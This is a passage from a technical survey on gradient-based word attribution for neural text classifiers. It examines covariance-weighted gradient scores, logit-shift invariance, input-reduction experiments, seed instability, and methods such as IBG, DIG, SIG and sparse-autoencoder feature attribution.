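Neutral-looking words make an explanation less plausible, but they don't show that it is unfaithful, because the classifier may have relied on them. Melamed and Caruana did not remove the words to see whether the prediction changed, or plant a shortcut whose location they knew.

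Melamed and Caruana's comparison gives some reason to think the neutral words did matter. LIME and SHAP, which both compare outputs with words present and absent, picked several of the same words as the norm. They suggest that these methods share the bias towards off-manifold directions. But LIME removes whole words and takes no small steps in embedding space, so leftover slopes cannot distort its scores in the same way. An equally good explanation is that the classifier used those words.

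The second example is a malicious script written in PowerShell, a language for administering computers. The norm highlights routine network settings at the start, while the proposed method highlights commands that download and run hidden code. An expert would prefer the second explanation, but if the detector relied on the routine settings, a security team would need to know, because attackers could change them. One review and one script can't show which method is more faithful in general.

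If the original classifier has learned an unusual pattern that the retrained ones haven't, the agreement filter tends to remove the evidence of it. The explanation then describes what such classifiers usually learn from the data, which may differ from what the original uses.

Comparing gradient directions also requires all the networks to use the same embedding table. If each network learned its own, their coordinates would differ, and gradients with the same meaning could look unrelated. Melamed and Caruana treat embedding as part of preparing the input, which suggests that the networks share a table.

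### Weighting slopes by how much words vary

Another approach keeps the whole gradient but gives each direction a weight according to how much real words differ along it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings in the vocabulary, and define the word score as

√(gᵀΣg)

If we replace the word with a random word from the vocabulary, the first-order change in the output depends on which word we draw. The score is the standard deviation of that change, so it measures the typical effect of swapping in a real word. If the embeddings don't vary in some direction, the gradient in that direction adds nothing to the score, even if it is large.

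The score also does not depend on the coordinates. Replacing every embedding e with Ae changes Σ to AΣAᵀ and g to A⁻ᵀg, so

g′ᵀΣ′g′ = gᵀA⁻¹ · AΣAᵀ · A⁻ᵀg = gᵀΣg

Adding a constant vector to every embedding changes neither g nor Σ. In the example with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2), suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The scores are then 3 and 2. The tenfold stretch raises the first coordinate's variance to 100 and reduces the first word's gradient to (0.3, 0), so its score is still √(0.3² × 100) = 3.

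Suppose that in the example of "dull", "film" and "plot", the first coordinate has a variance of 1 across the vocabulary and the second has a variance of 0.01.

| | dull | film | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 1.2) | (2, −2) |
| L2 norm | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.83 |
| √(gᵀΣg) | 1.50 | 1.21 | 2.01 |

"Dull" passes "film", because half of the squared norm of "film" came from a coordinate that hardly varies. "Plot" stays first because it also has the steepest slope along the first coordinate. (In such a vocabulary, the embedding that "plot" had earlier, with a second coordinate of 0.9, would be a rare exception.)

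The formula is an illustration here, but it is closely related to existing work. If we measure embedding steps with the inner product of Park and colleagues, using input embeddings instead of output vectors, √(gᵀΣg) is the largest first-order change that a step of length 1 can cause. PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues tested on images, also uses the covariance of the inputs. For a linear model whose words vary independently, it gives each word a share of the output proportional to gᵀΣg. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a method for tabular data, instead multiplies the gradient by a matrix built from the gradients of training examples, so its scores still change when we stretch a coordinate.

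The closest measure to √(gᵀΣg) is the L2 norm that Madsen and colleagues used in their masking experiments, which is the square root of the sum of (g · e)² over every embedding e in the vocabulary. It differs only by a constant factor and in not subtracting the average embedding. They didn't compare it with the ordinary norm, so their results don't show whether the weighting helped.

The weighting can change the ranking only if embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If Σ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is nearly a rescaled L2 norm. This can be checked from the embedding table, since Σ for BERT is only a 768 × 768 matrix. Timkey and van Schijndel found that no small group of coordinates dominates the similarity of BERT's input embeddings. This suggests that the difference between the weighted score and the L2 norm may be modest for BERT, although directions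 that combine many coordinates could still vary unequally.

The score also keeps some of the norm's limitations. It has no sign, and it uses a first-order approximation for steps as large as the distance between two words. It treats every word in the vocabulary as an equally likely replacement, even those that would make no sense in the sentence. Giving common words more weight would change Σ and possibly the ranking, so the score depends on the choice of reference words, much as integrated gradients depend on a baseline.

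## When do gradient scores highlight irrelevant words?

Every aggregation rule starts from the same gradient, so none can add information the gradient lacks. Saturation can flatten the slopes for an important word, and off-manifold slopes can inflate the score of an irrelevant word. Gradients can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the embedding space. But a highlight that looks odd may still be correct, because classifiers sometimes rely on odd words.

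### Adding the same function to every logit

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 6 and 4. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can vary from one input to the next. Adding any function g of the input to every logit keeps the probabilities the same for every text but changes the gradient of each logit from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g. Since g is arbitrary, the new gradient can be almost anything.

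Suppose a classifier reads "dull today", with logits of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". The embedding of "dull" is (2, 0) and that of "today" is (0.5, 0). The gradient of the "negative" logit is (1.5, 0) with respect to "dull", and that of the "positive" logit is (−0.5, 0). Both logits have a gradient of (0.1, 0) with respect to "today". Now suppose we add g to both logits, where g is eight times the first coordinate of "today", or 4 for this text. The logits become 6 and 4, and their gradients with respect to "today" both become (8.1, 0).

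| Output explained | dull, L2 norm | today, L2 norm | dull, gradient × input | today, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative" logit, without g | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| "Negative" logit, with g | 1.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 4.05 |
| Difference of logits, with or without g | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Probability of "negative", with or without g | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

With g added, "today" ranks first under both rules, even though changing it slightly affects neither probability. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would also give "today" 4 extra points.

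The added function cancels if we explain the difference between the two logits. It also cancels for the probability, because with two classes

∇p₁ = p₁p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

so the probability and the difference rank the words identically. The difference has the advantage that its slopes don't shrink when the classifier is confident. A classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid avoids the problem altogether, since adding anything to its logit would change the probability. With three or more classes, g cancels both in the log probability and in the difference between any two logits, but these can rank words differently.

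The high score for "today" is wrong only as an explanation of why the classifier preferred "negative" to "positive".

Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest what g might be in a trained network. They read each logit as the logarithm of the joint probability of the input and the class, up to a constant. That logarithm splits into two parts:

log p(text, class) = log p(class | text) + log p(text)

The second part is the same for every class, so it acts as g. Training on labels constrains only the first part. On this reading, a word can have a steep logit gradient because it makes the whole text more or less typical, regardless of the text's class.

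A common part can survive training in the last layer of a network, which computes the logits z_c = w_c · h, where h is the vector from the layer below and w_c holds the weights for class c. The slopes of the usual loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the vectors w_c. Any common part of the random starting weights therefore remains unless regularisation shrinks it. A developer can check how much this matters by comparing the word rankings for the logit with those for the logit difference.

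Tests on images do not settle which output to explain. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for explaining probabilities, though log probabilities gave mostly similar results in its preliminary tests. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant regions better when they explained logits. The freedom to add g may therefore do little harm in many trained networks.

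Explaining the loss or the probability removes g, but the gradients can still be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret imagine adding a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by up to 10. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer can make a language model's gradients misleading while keeping its predictions nearly the same.

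### Nonsense that keeps the answer

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) scored each word of an input by gradient × input and removed the lowest-scoring word. They then rescored the remaining words and repeated the process for as long as the prediction stayed the same. If the scores were right, the words left at the end should have been the ones that mattered to the prediction.

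They tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. To make these as short as possible, they used beam search, also trying to remove words with slightly higher scores.

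The remnants often had only one or two words. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the remnant was "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could rarely answer from such remnants. When they chose between these and equally short remnants made by removing words at random, they picked each about half the time on most tasks.

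The table also shows results after Feng and colleagues trained the models further, rewarding uncertain predictions on the remnants. Human accuracy for SQuAD is an F1 score, which gives partial credit. For SNLI, it covers only pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of remnant | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Human accuracy, full input | 80.6 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
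| Human accuracy, remnant | 31.7 | 27.7 | 40.6 |
| Average length after further training | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |
| Human accuracy, remnant after further training | 51.6 | 32.4 | 51.9 |

The further training hardly changed the models' accuracy on full inputs, but it made the remnants longer and more sensible. One remnant went from "Did" to "spend Astor money on?"

Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models' overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data. In an example that supports this, a paragraph says where each of two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word with the lowest score was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. The low score was therefore accurate, even though it looks absurd, because the model did not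 need the word.

The remnants are weaker evidence about which words the model used in the full question. A model that still gives the right answer after seeing only "did" need not have relied on "did" before, because it may have a default answer for that paragraph. The scores also change as words are removed. In another question, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. Those scores came from leaving out each word in turn, so this instability is not limited to gradients.

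Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the shortening without gradients, at each step removing the word whose absence left the model most confident. With BERT, this still shortened SQuAD questions from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 on average, so errors in the gradient cannot be the main reason the shortened questions are nonsensical. The most common result, in 40% of cases, was an empty question, where BERT could produce the answer from the paragraph alone.

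Models trained from different random starts left similar remnants, with an average overlap of 57%, compared with 14% when words were removed at random. The remnants also helped models trained on other datasets, closing an average of 46.6% of the gap in performance between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Longpre and colleagues conclude that some of these words may carry useful signals that people don't recognise. When they trained models to be uncertain about remnants, average performance on other datasets fell slightly, by 2.7 points, which fits that view.

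### The same classifier trained twice

A gradient score can also change when a developer retrains a classifier with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights and other random choices. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of classifiers whose training differed only in the starting weights of the classification head, the last few layers that turn the text's representation into a label. The paper tested BERT and three related models on four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to 88–98% of texts, depending on the dataset and model.

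For texts with the same label, they compared each classifier's highest-scoring 25% of tokens. Overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They used L2 norms for the gradient methods because gradient × input had done worse in nearly all their erasure tests.

The average overlap for the plain gradient was 68%, which means that each list shared about four fifths of its tokens with the other. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. The agreement was therefore substantial, but the lists for individual sentences could differ a lot. Zafar and colleagues give the example of a film review that praises "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Both classifiers labelled it positive, but only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists. The first classifier's list also included "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie", and the second's also included "heart", "suspense"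 and the two pieces of "deftly".

This does not necessarily show that the scores are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for text, because a review often contains several words of praise and two classifiers can reach the same label from different words. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as a possible cause of their results.

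The differences can be larger with other methods. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained 200 copies of a French relative of BERT to separate news from opinion articles, and explained the predictions with a version of LRP. Among the 100 copies with the most similar accuracy, between 95.0% and 95.7%, the correlation between the copies' explanations was only 0.13 for one short text and 0.38 for another.

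For one news article, two of the copies gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third highlighted "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three classified the article correctly. All three explanations could be faithful, since news and opinion can differ in punctuation as well as vocabulary, though a reader would probably trust the third most. Removing the quotation marks and seeing which copies lose confidence would be a more useful check than judging the explanations by how they look.

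Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the model's instability from the explanation method's. They added noise either to the word embeddings or directly to the output probabilities. Only the noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings much, so they attributed the instability to the model. But they tested LIME and two related methods, which use the output probabilities. Gradient methods use the slopes of the output, which don't change when a constant is added to it, so the result doesn't rule out gradient methods as a source of instability.

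The plain gradient avoids one source of disagreement because computing it twice for the same model and text gives the same result. SHAP uses random sampling, so its scores can change between runs. On two larger tabular datasets, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that rerunning the explanation caused more disagreement than retraining the model.

### A trained encoder with a random head

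Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with what they call an untrained one. For the plain gradient, the overlap was slightly higher than between two trained classifiers, though they had expected it to be much lower.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad, L2 norm | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 56% | 50% |
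| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The name "untrained" is misleading. They gave the classifier a new random head but kept its trained encoder, the part of the network that turns the text into a vector h for the head. By the chain rule, the gradient for token i is

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀu

where Jᵢ contains the slopes of h with respect to the token's embedding, and u is the gradient of the output with respect to h. A new head changes u but leaves every Jᵢ the same. If changing a token's embedding moves h a lot in most directions, the token will have a large gradient norm for almost any head. Two separately trained classifiers, by contrast, can differ in both Jᵢ and u. This would explain why their overlap was no higher.

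If this is the explanation, the norm partly measures how strongly a token affects the encoder's summary of the text, whether or not the head uses that part of the summary. A token irrelevant to the label could then score high. The much lower overlap for SHAP also supports this explanation, because it suggests that the trained and random heads respond differently when words are removed. But SHAP scores are signed, so a word that supports the label with one head and opposes it with the other moves from the top of the SHAP ranking to the bottom, while its gradient norm can stay high. Repeating the comparison with absolute SHAP values would show how much of the gap comes from the sign.

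Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with an "unknown" token, from highest-scoring to lowest, until the prediction changed. For BERT with a random head on SST-2, this took 42% of the tokens with gradient norms and 49% in random order. They count this as another failure, but a faithful method should beat a random order here, because even a classifier with a random head responds to some words more than others. The test is still a useful warning that good erasure results do not show that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

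### When the evidence is a missing word

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied when explanations depend most on the random seed. They trained 200 models for each task and again used LRP, not plain gradients. They measured stability by correlating each model's word scores for a text with the average scores from the other models.

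In their simplest task, each sentence had ten words and contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The models classified every test sentence correctly. The explanations were almost perfectly stable, and only the name scored high. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training made the explanations slightly less stable.

They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the class depended only on whether "John" was present. Accuracy was still perfect, but for sentences without "John" the correlation fell to around 0.7. The scores were more evenly spread, with the highest averages near the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

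Here the model predicts correctly because "John" does not appear in the sentence. A heatmap can't show this because it colours only the words that are there. A developer who saw a high score on the first word might wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. The same could happen with a classifier that treats a comment as harmless because it contains no insults. Inserting the missing word and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the model relied on its absence.

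On real tasks, Loncour and colleagues also found that explanations were more stable for scientific abstracts than for French news and opinion articles. The models sorted the abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8% accuracy, compared with about 96% accuracy on the French articles. They suspect this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, although the texts also differed in length and language.

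### Large gradients in redundant components

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, asked a related question about transformer components rather than words. Ye trained small models, with 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks, to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists.

For each component, Ye measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights. As a causal test, Ye also replaced the component's output with its average and recorded the fall in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten random starts.

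Some attention heads in the sorting models had large gradients but seemed unimportant. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Each model had three or four such heads on average, so their separate effects would add up to about 11 points, and the joint damage was about four times as large. Ye describes it as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint effect with the average effect of removing one head.

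Ye concludes that the components can compensate for each other and that gradients overvalue them. But the large gradients correctly indicated that the components mattered as a group. Removing one at a time underestimated the group's role because the others could compensate. Erasure tests on words have the same weakness when two words carry the same evidence.

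## Does selecting or learning dimensions improve the explanation?

Cheng and colleagues found that only some of BERT's dimensions seemed to matter for judging opinions. They then built a method that learns a small set of dimensions for each dataset and bases part of every word score on them. Results in erasure tests improved sharply, in one case almost threefold. But the method also changes the classifier, and most of the improvement probably comes from that change rather than from a better way of explaining the classifier. Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and change only where, or in which direction, they measure slopes.

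### A bottleneck beside the embeddings

The method, called IBG, inserts a small trainable module between BERT's embeddings and the rest of the network. For a token with embedding x, which stays frozen during training, the steps are:

1. Two linear layers turn the 768 numbers of x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a few new dimensions. Cheng and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 300 dimensions.
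2. The compressed vector is x̂ = μ + σz, where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. A matrix W projects x̂ back to 768 dimensions, and the module adds the result to the embedding: x′ = x + Wx̂.
4. The rest of BERT uses x′ to classify the opinion.

The information bottleneck is a principle for deciding what a compressed vector should keep: as much as possible about the label y, and as little as possible about everything else in x. Mutual information, I(a; b), measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The module should therefore minimise β·I(x; x̂) − I(y; x̂), where β sets the price of keeping information. Neither term is practical to compute, so training minimises a substitute:

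L = L_CE + β · KL[p(x̂ | x), q(x̂)]

L_CE is the usual classification loss. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of x̂ for this token lies from q, a standard normal distribution that is the same for every token. For a single dimension it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but that dimension of x̂ is pure noise. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it can distinguish the word from others, at a penalty of about 2.3. A dimension stays informative only if it lowers the classification loss enough to offset its penalty.

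The module adds to x instead of replacing it, and the penalty limits only what the module adds. All 768 original numbers therefore still reach the rest of BERT, although Cheng and colleagues describe the method as eliminating redundant information from the embedding.

The word score combines gradient × input for the two vectors, without signs:

(1 − α)|x · ∂F/∂x| + α|x̂ · ∂F/∂x̂|

F is the classifier's output, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The second part looks like a score from a different space, but by the chain rule

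x̂ · ∂F/∂x̂ = (Wx̂) · g

where g is the ordinary 768-dimensional gradient with respect to x′. The new part is therefore the dot product of the full gradient with the vector that the module added to the word. Suppose, in two dimensions, that g = (1, −2), x = (2, 1) and Wx̂ = (0.3, −0.4). If the software holds x̂ fixed when it differentiates with respect to x, the first part is |2 − 2| = 0, the second is |0.3 + 0.8| = 1.1, and the word scores 0.55. In effect the module learns a direction for each word, and the second part of the score counts only the slope along it.

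### Results on reviews

Cheng and colleagues measured AOPC as the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the highest-scoring words are removed. The table compares the original BERT classifier, explained by gradient × input, with the classifier that has the new module. The middle columns come from an ablation that kept the module but dropped the bottleneck penalty.

| Dataset | AOPC, original | AOPC, module without penalty | AOPC, full method | Post-hoc accuracy, original | Post-hoc accuracy, module without penalty | Post-hoc accuracy, full method |
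|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap14 | 11.13 | 18.63 | 17.77 | 67.02 | 71.09 | 75.16 |
| Res14 | 9.88 | 28.94 | 28.35 | 62.71 | 72.71 | 84.24 |
| Res15 | 10.60 | 17.28 | 17.28 | 76.73 | 78.57 | 81.34 |
| Res16 | 10.53 | 17.76 | 20.39 | 79.17 | 82.46 | 83.33 |

The full method improved both measures on every dataset. Task accuracy also rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points, for example from 90.47% to 91.29% on Res14. Performance was best with 10 or 20 compressed dimensions and fell with more. The original embedding bypasses the bottleneck, so 10 or 20 is not the number of dimensions the classifier needs.

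The penalty, which is the information bottleneck itself, does not explain the rise in AOPC. Without it, AOPC was equal or higher on three of the four datasets. However, the penalty raised post-hoc accuracy on all four datasets, including by 11.5 points on Res14.

The size of the gain also depends on which explanation of the original classifier is used for comparison. On Res15, integrated gradients on the original BERT reached an AOPC of 16.59 and a post-hoc accuracy of 80.88, nearly as high as the full method. Cheng and colleagues also tested a second classifier, DualGCN-BERT, which adds grammatical links between words. Its AOPC on Res14 rose from 11.65 to 27.18, but its post-hoc accuracy rose only from 77.65 to 78.71. SmoothGrad on the original version reached 80.24. They suggest that masking many words damages the grammatical structure this classifier depends on.

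### A better explanation or a different model?

The module changes how the classifier treats reviews, so an excellent explanation of the new classifier may still reveal little about the old one. On Res15, the F1 score averaged equally over the three classes rose from 61.73 to 78.32, while accuracy changed by only 1.4 points, so the rarer classes must have gained most. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-Enhanced Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, used a bottleneck on the same task purely to make predictions more accurate and robust.

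Comparing AOPC between the two classifiers is also unreliable, because a model that relies on fewer words gets a higher AOPC even when the explanations are perfect. Edin and colleagues list a 2020 paper by Chen and Ji among the studies affected by this problem, and Cheng and colleagues say they followed that paper's evaluation.

In another experiment in the same paper, Cheng and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and varied α, which shifts the score between the original embedding and the compressed vector. Giving more weight to the compressed vector made both measures only slightly higher than giving more weight to the original embedding. Yet on Res14 the full method's AOPC was 18 points above that of the original classifier. If ordinary gradient × input does nearly as well on the new classifier, most of those 18 points came from the change of classifier. This inference is not certain,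 since a small weight can still affect the ranking when one part of the score is much larger than the other.

The results from Cheng and colleagues also don't test the objection to norms that motivated their method, because their "Simple Gradient" baseline is a dot product. The dot product did much worse than the L2 norm on BERT with planted shortcuts, so a comparison with it can't show whether a learned selection of dimensions would beat the norm.

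### The experiment that would settle it

A clean test would keep the classifier fixed and change only the dimensions that count. One could fine-tune BERT on reviews with a planted shortcut, confirm that it uses the shortcut, and freeze it. Then a separate set of texts would serve to choose 20 directions, either by picking the steepest coordinates or by training a small projection. On new texts, one would rank the words by:

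- the L2 norm of the whole gradient
- the L2 norm of its part along the 20 chosen directions
- the L2 norm of its part along 20 random directions
- gradient × input

Selection helps if the chosen directions identify the shortcut more often than both the whole gradient and random directions do. Random directions are a necessary control because even a few may preserve the ranking of words well. The length of a random projection is roughly proportional to the original vector's length, typically within about 16% for 20 directions.

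The same four rules could then be applied to a second classifier that includes the module. Better explanations from all four would mean that the module makes the classifier easier to explain, whereas an improvement only for the learned directions would support the new score. The comparison would need several training runs of each classifier, since Cheng and colleagues report single figures with no measure of spread. The planted cue should also be harder to find than a single unusual token, which the norm already finds in BERT almost every time.

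With the noise switched off in the module's formula, x′ is x after a fixed linear adjustment, so the classifier is an ordinary BERT with adjusted embeddings. Any standard score can be computed from x′, so the norm of g could also be easily compared with the proposed score on the same predictions.

### A path through the neighbourhood of real words

Gradients in empty regions of embedding space may be misleading even if every dimension matters. Melamed and Caruana responded by filtering out words with large gradients. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, instead changed the points where the integrated gradients method computes gradients. The usual straight line from a padding token to "good" passes through points far from any word, where the model has had no training.

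Their method, DIG, builds the path backwards from the word to the baseline. At each step it picks one of the current word's nearest neighbours as an anchor and adjusts it so that every coordinate lies between the current word and the baseline. Suppose the word is at (2, 3), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (1.5, 3.4). Only the second coordinate is out of range, so with 30 steps the method replaces it with 3 − 3/30 = 2.9, and the path goes through (1.5, 2.9). The search then continues from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

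Each word's score is the sum of slope times step along this path, so in theory the scores still total the difference in output between the text and the baseline. On DistilBERT with SST-2, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. When Sanyal and Ren removed the top 20% of words, comprehensiveness was 0.31 for the better version of DIG and 0.25 for integrated gradients. They report an improvement in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, though some margins are negligible. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.148 for DIG and 0.149 for integrated gradients.

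Closeness to real words probably did not produce the gains. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Their log-odds measure is the change in the log probability of the predicted class after masking the top-scoring words, so lower is better. For DistilBERT on IMDB, it was −0.45 for integrated gradients, −0.83 with random anchors and −0.88 for the best version of DIG. Random anchors gave about 90% of the gain in that setting. The correlation between closeness and log-odds ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine settings, but each correlation is based on only three methods.

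People ranked the DIG highlights above those of integrated gradients, which is evidence of plausibility. The search takes time proportional to the number of words, steps and neighbours, and the steps must run one after another. Adding steps also made the approximation worse. The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output grew from 2% with 10 steps to 11% with 300, whereas for integrated gradients it shrank from 8% to below 1%.

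### Moving one word at a time

Ordinary integrated gradients blend every word of the sentence with the baseline at once. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that these blended sentences can mean something quite different from the original. The proposed method, SIG, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps all the other words intact.

Enguehard tested the three methods with padding and with the mask token as the baseline. The table shows comprehensiveness for BERT.

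| Method | SST-2, padding | SST-2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | Rotten Tomatoes, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.307 |
| DIG | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.267 | 0.293 |
| SIG | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

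Gradient × input uses no baseline, and its results are nearly constant, which suggests that the test hardly changed between the two sets of figures. With the padding token as the baseline, DIG beats ordinary integrated gradients. With the mask token, the order reverses, including for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Changing the baseline token therefore affected the results more than routing the path near real words did.

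SIG had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine settings with the mask baseline. But there is a much cheaper way to get essentially the same ranking. Enguehard notes that for each word, the scores of its coordinates add up to

F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

This is the leave-one-out score. The final step divides every word's total by the same number, so SIG and leave-one-out would rank the words identically if the integral were exact. For a 25-word sentence and 50 steps, SIG computes 1,250 gradients, while leave-one-out needs 26 forward passes and has no approximation error. Approximation error may be why SIG did slightly worse on SST-2 with 10 steps (0.373) than with 50 (0.392). Enguehard did not include leave-one-out in the comparison.

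The equivalence casts doubt on the explanation that SIG succeeds because it preserves the sentence's meaning along the path, because the total depends only on the path's two ends, whatever the slopes between them. The equivalence also means that SIG, like leave-one-out, has an advantage in tests that mask words, and that it can give low scores to two words that carry the same evidence.

The method takes considerable computing time. On one GPU, computing explanations for SST-2 took about an hour per model, but 2,000 IMDB reviews took around five days for BERT or RoBERTa.

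The mask token is a sensible baseline only for models that have learned to use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses it as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. Models trained only to predict the next token have no such symbol for missing information. Even a diffusion model is trained on tokens that are each either masked or real, not on the blends of the two that lie between the ends of the path.

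For generative models, studies disagree on whether integrating gradients along a path improves attribution. Liu and colleagues found that integrating from a zero baseline made attribution slower and worse, and they attribute the worse results to unfamiliar points along the path. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses influential tokens to steer a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

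### Slopes along a word's own direction

Integrated Directional Gradients, which Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese proposed in 2021, keep the straight path but measure slopes only along the line from the baseline to the word or phrase in question. For a single word with embedding x and baseline b, this gives

(integrated gradients score) / ‖x − b‖

The result is the average slope along the line from the baseline to the word. Suppose one word has an integrated gradients score of 3 and lies at a distance of 2 from its baseline, and another has a score of 2 at a distance of 1. Dividing score by distance gives 1.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so their order reverses. Slopes in other directions, including those along which no word varies, don't affect the result, but they don't affect ordinary integrated gradients either once you sum over the dimensions.

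Dividing by the distance makes the score depend on the arbitrary scale of the coordinates. The gradient norm has the same drawback, but ordinary integrated gradients do not.

The method is mainly meant to score phrases. It takes the absolute value of the directional score for every group of words in the sentence's parse tree and rescales these values to add up to 1. The importance of "not good" then includes the values for "not", "good" and the pair together. Tests on two sentiment classifiers measured whether the method captured negation and conjunctions, not whether it ranked single words faithfully. It needs only modest extra computation because all the groups can share the same gradients, but the sentence has to be parsed.

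### Learned sparse features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to replace raw coordinates. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Each direction d is a feature, the number a is its activation, and c is a constant vector. Most activations are zero for any given text. Researchers hope the features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as praise, more often than single coordinates do.

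If g is the gradient of the output with respect to h, the gradient × input score of feature k is a_k(d_k · g). *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that "attribution patching" is a new name for gradient × input on internal units, and that this method is the same as single-step integrated gradients.

Suppose two features are active at 3 and 2, and the slopes along their directions are 0.5 and −0.6. Their scores are 1.5 and −1.2, so a developer can see that the first feature supported the output and the second opposed it. Adding them to get one score for the token gives (3d₁ + 2d₂) · g, which is ordinary gradient × input for the autoencoder's reconstructed vector, apart from the constant c. The new basis can therefore affect the token's score only through the constant, reconstruction errors, or a rule that drops some features or takes absolute values. The vectors inside the network also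 mix information from several tokens, so a score at one position reflects more than one word.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether scores for such features predict the effect of changing them. They used the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and sentences from SST-2. They first trained two probes (small classifiers), one linear and one a neural network, to predict sentiment from the features at the last token. After filtering, 116 features remained for the main test.

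They scored these features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Then they raised each feature's activation and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows rank correlations for the small neural probe. "Size" compares magnitudes, and "direction" compares signed values.

| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
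| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

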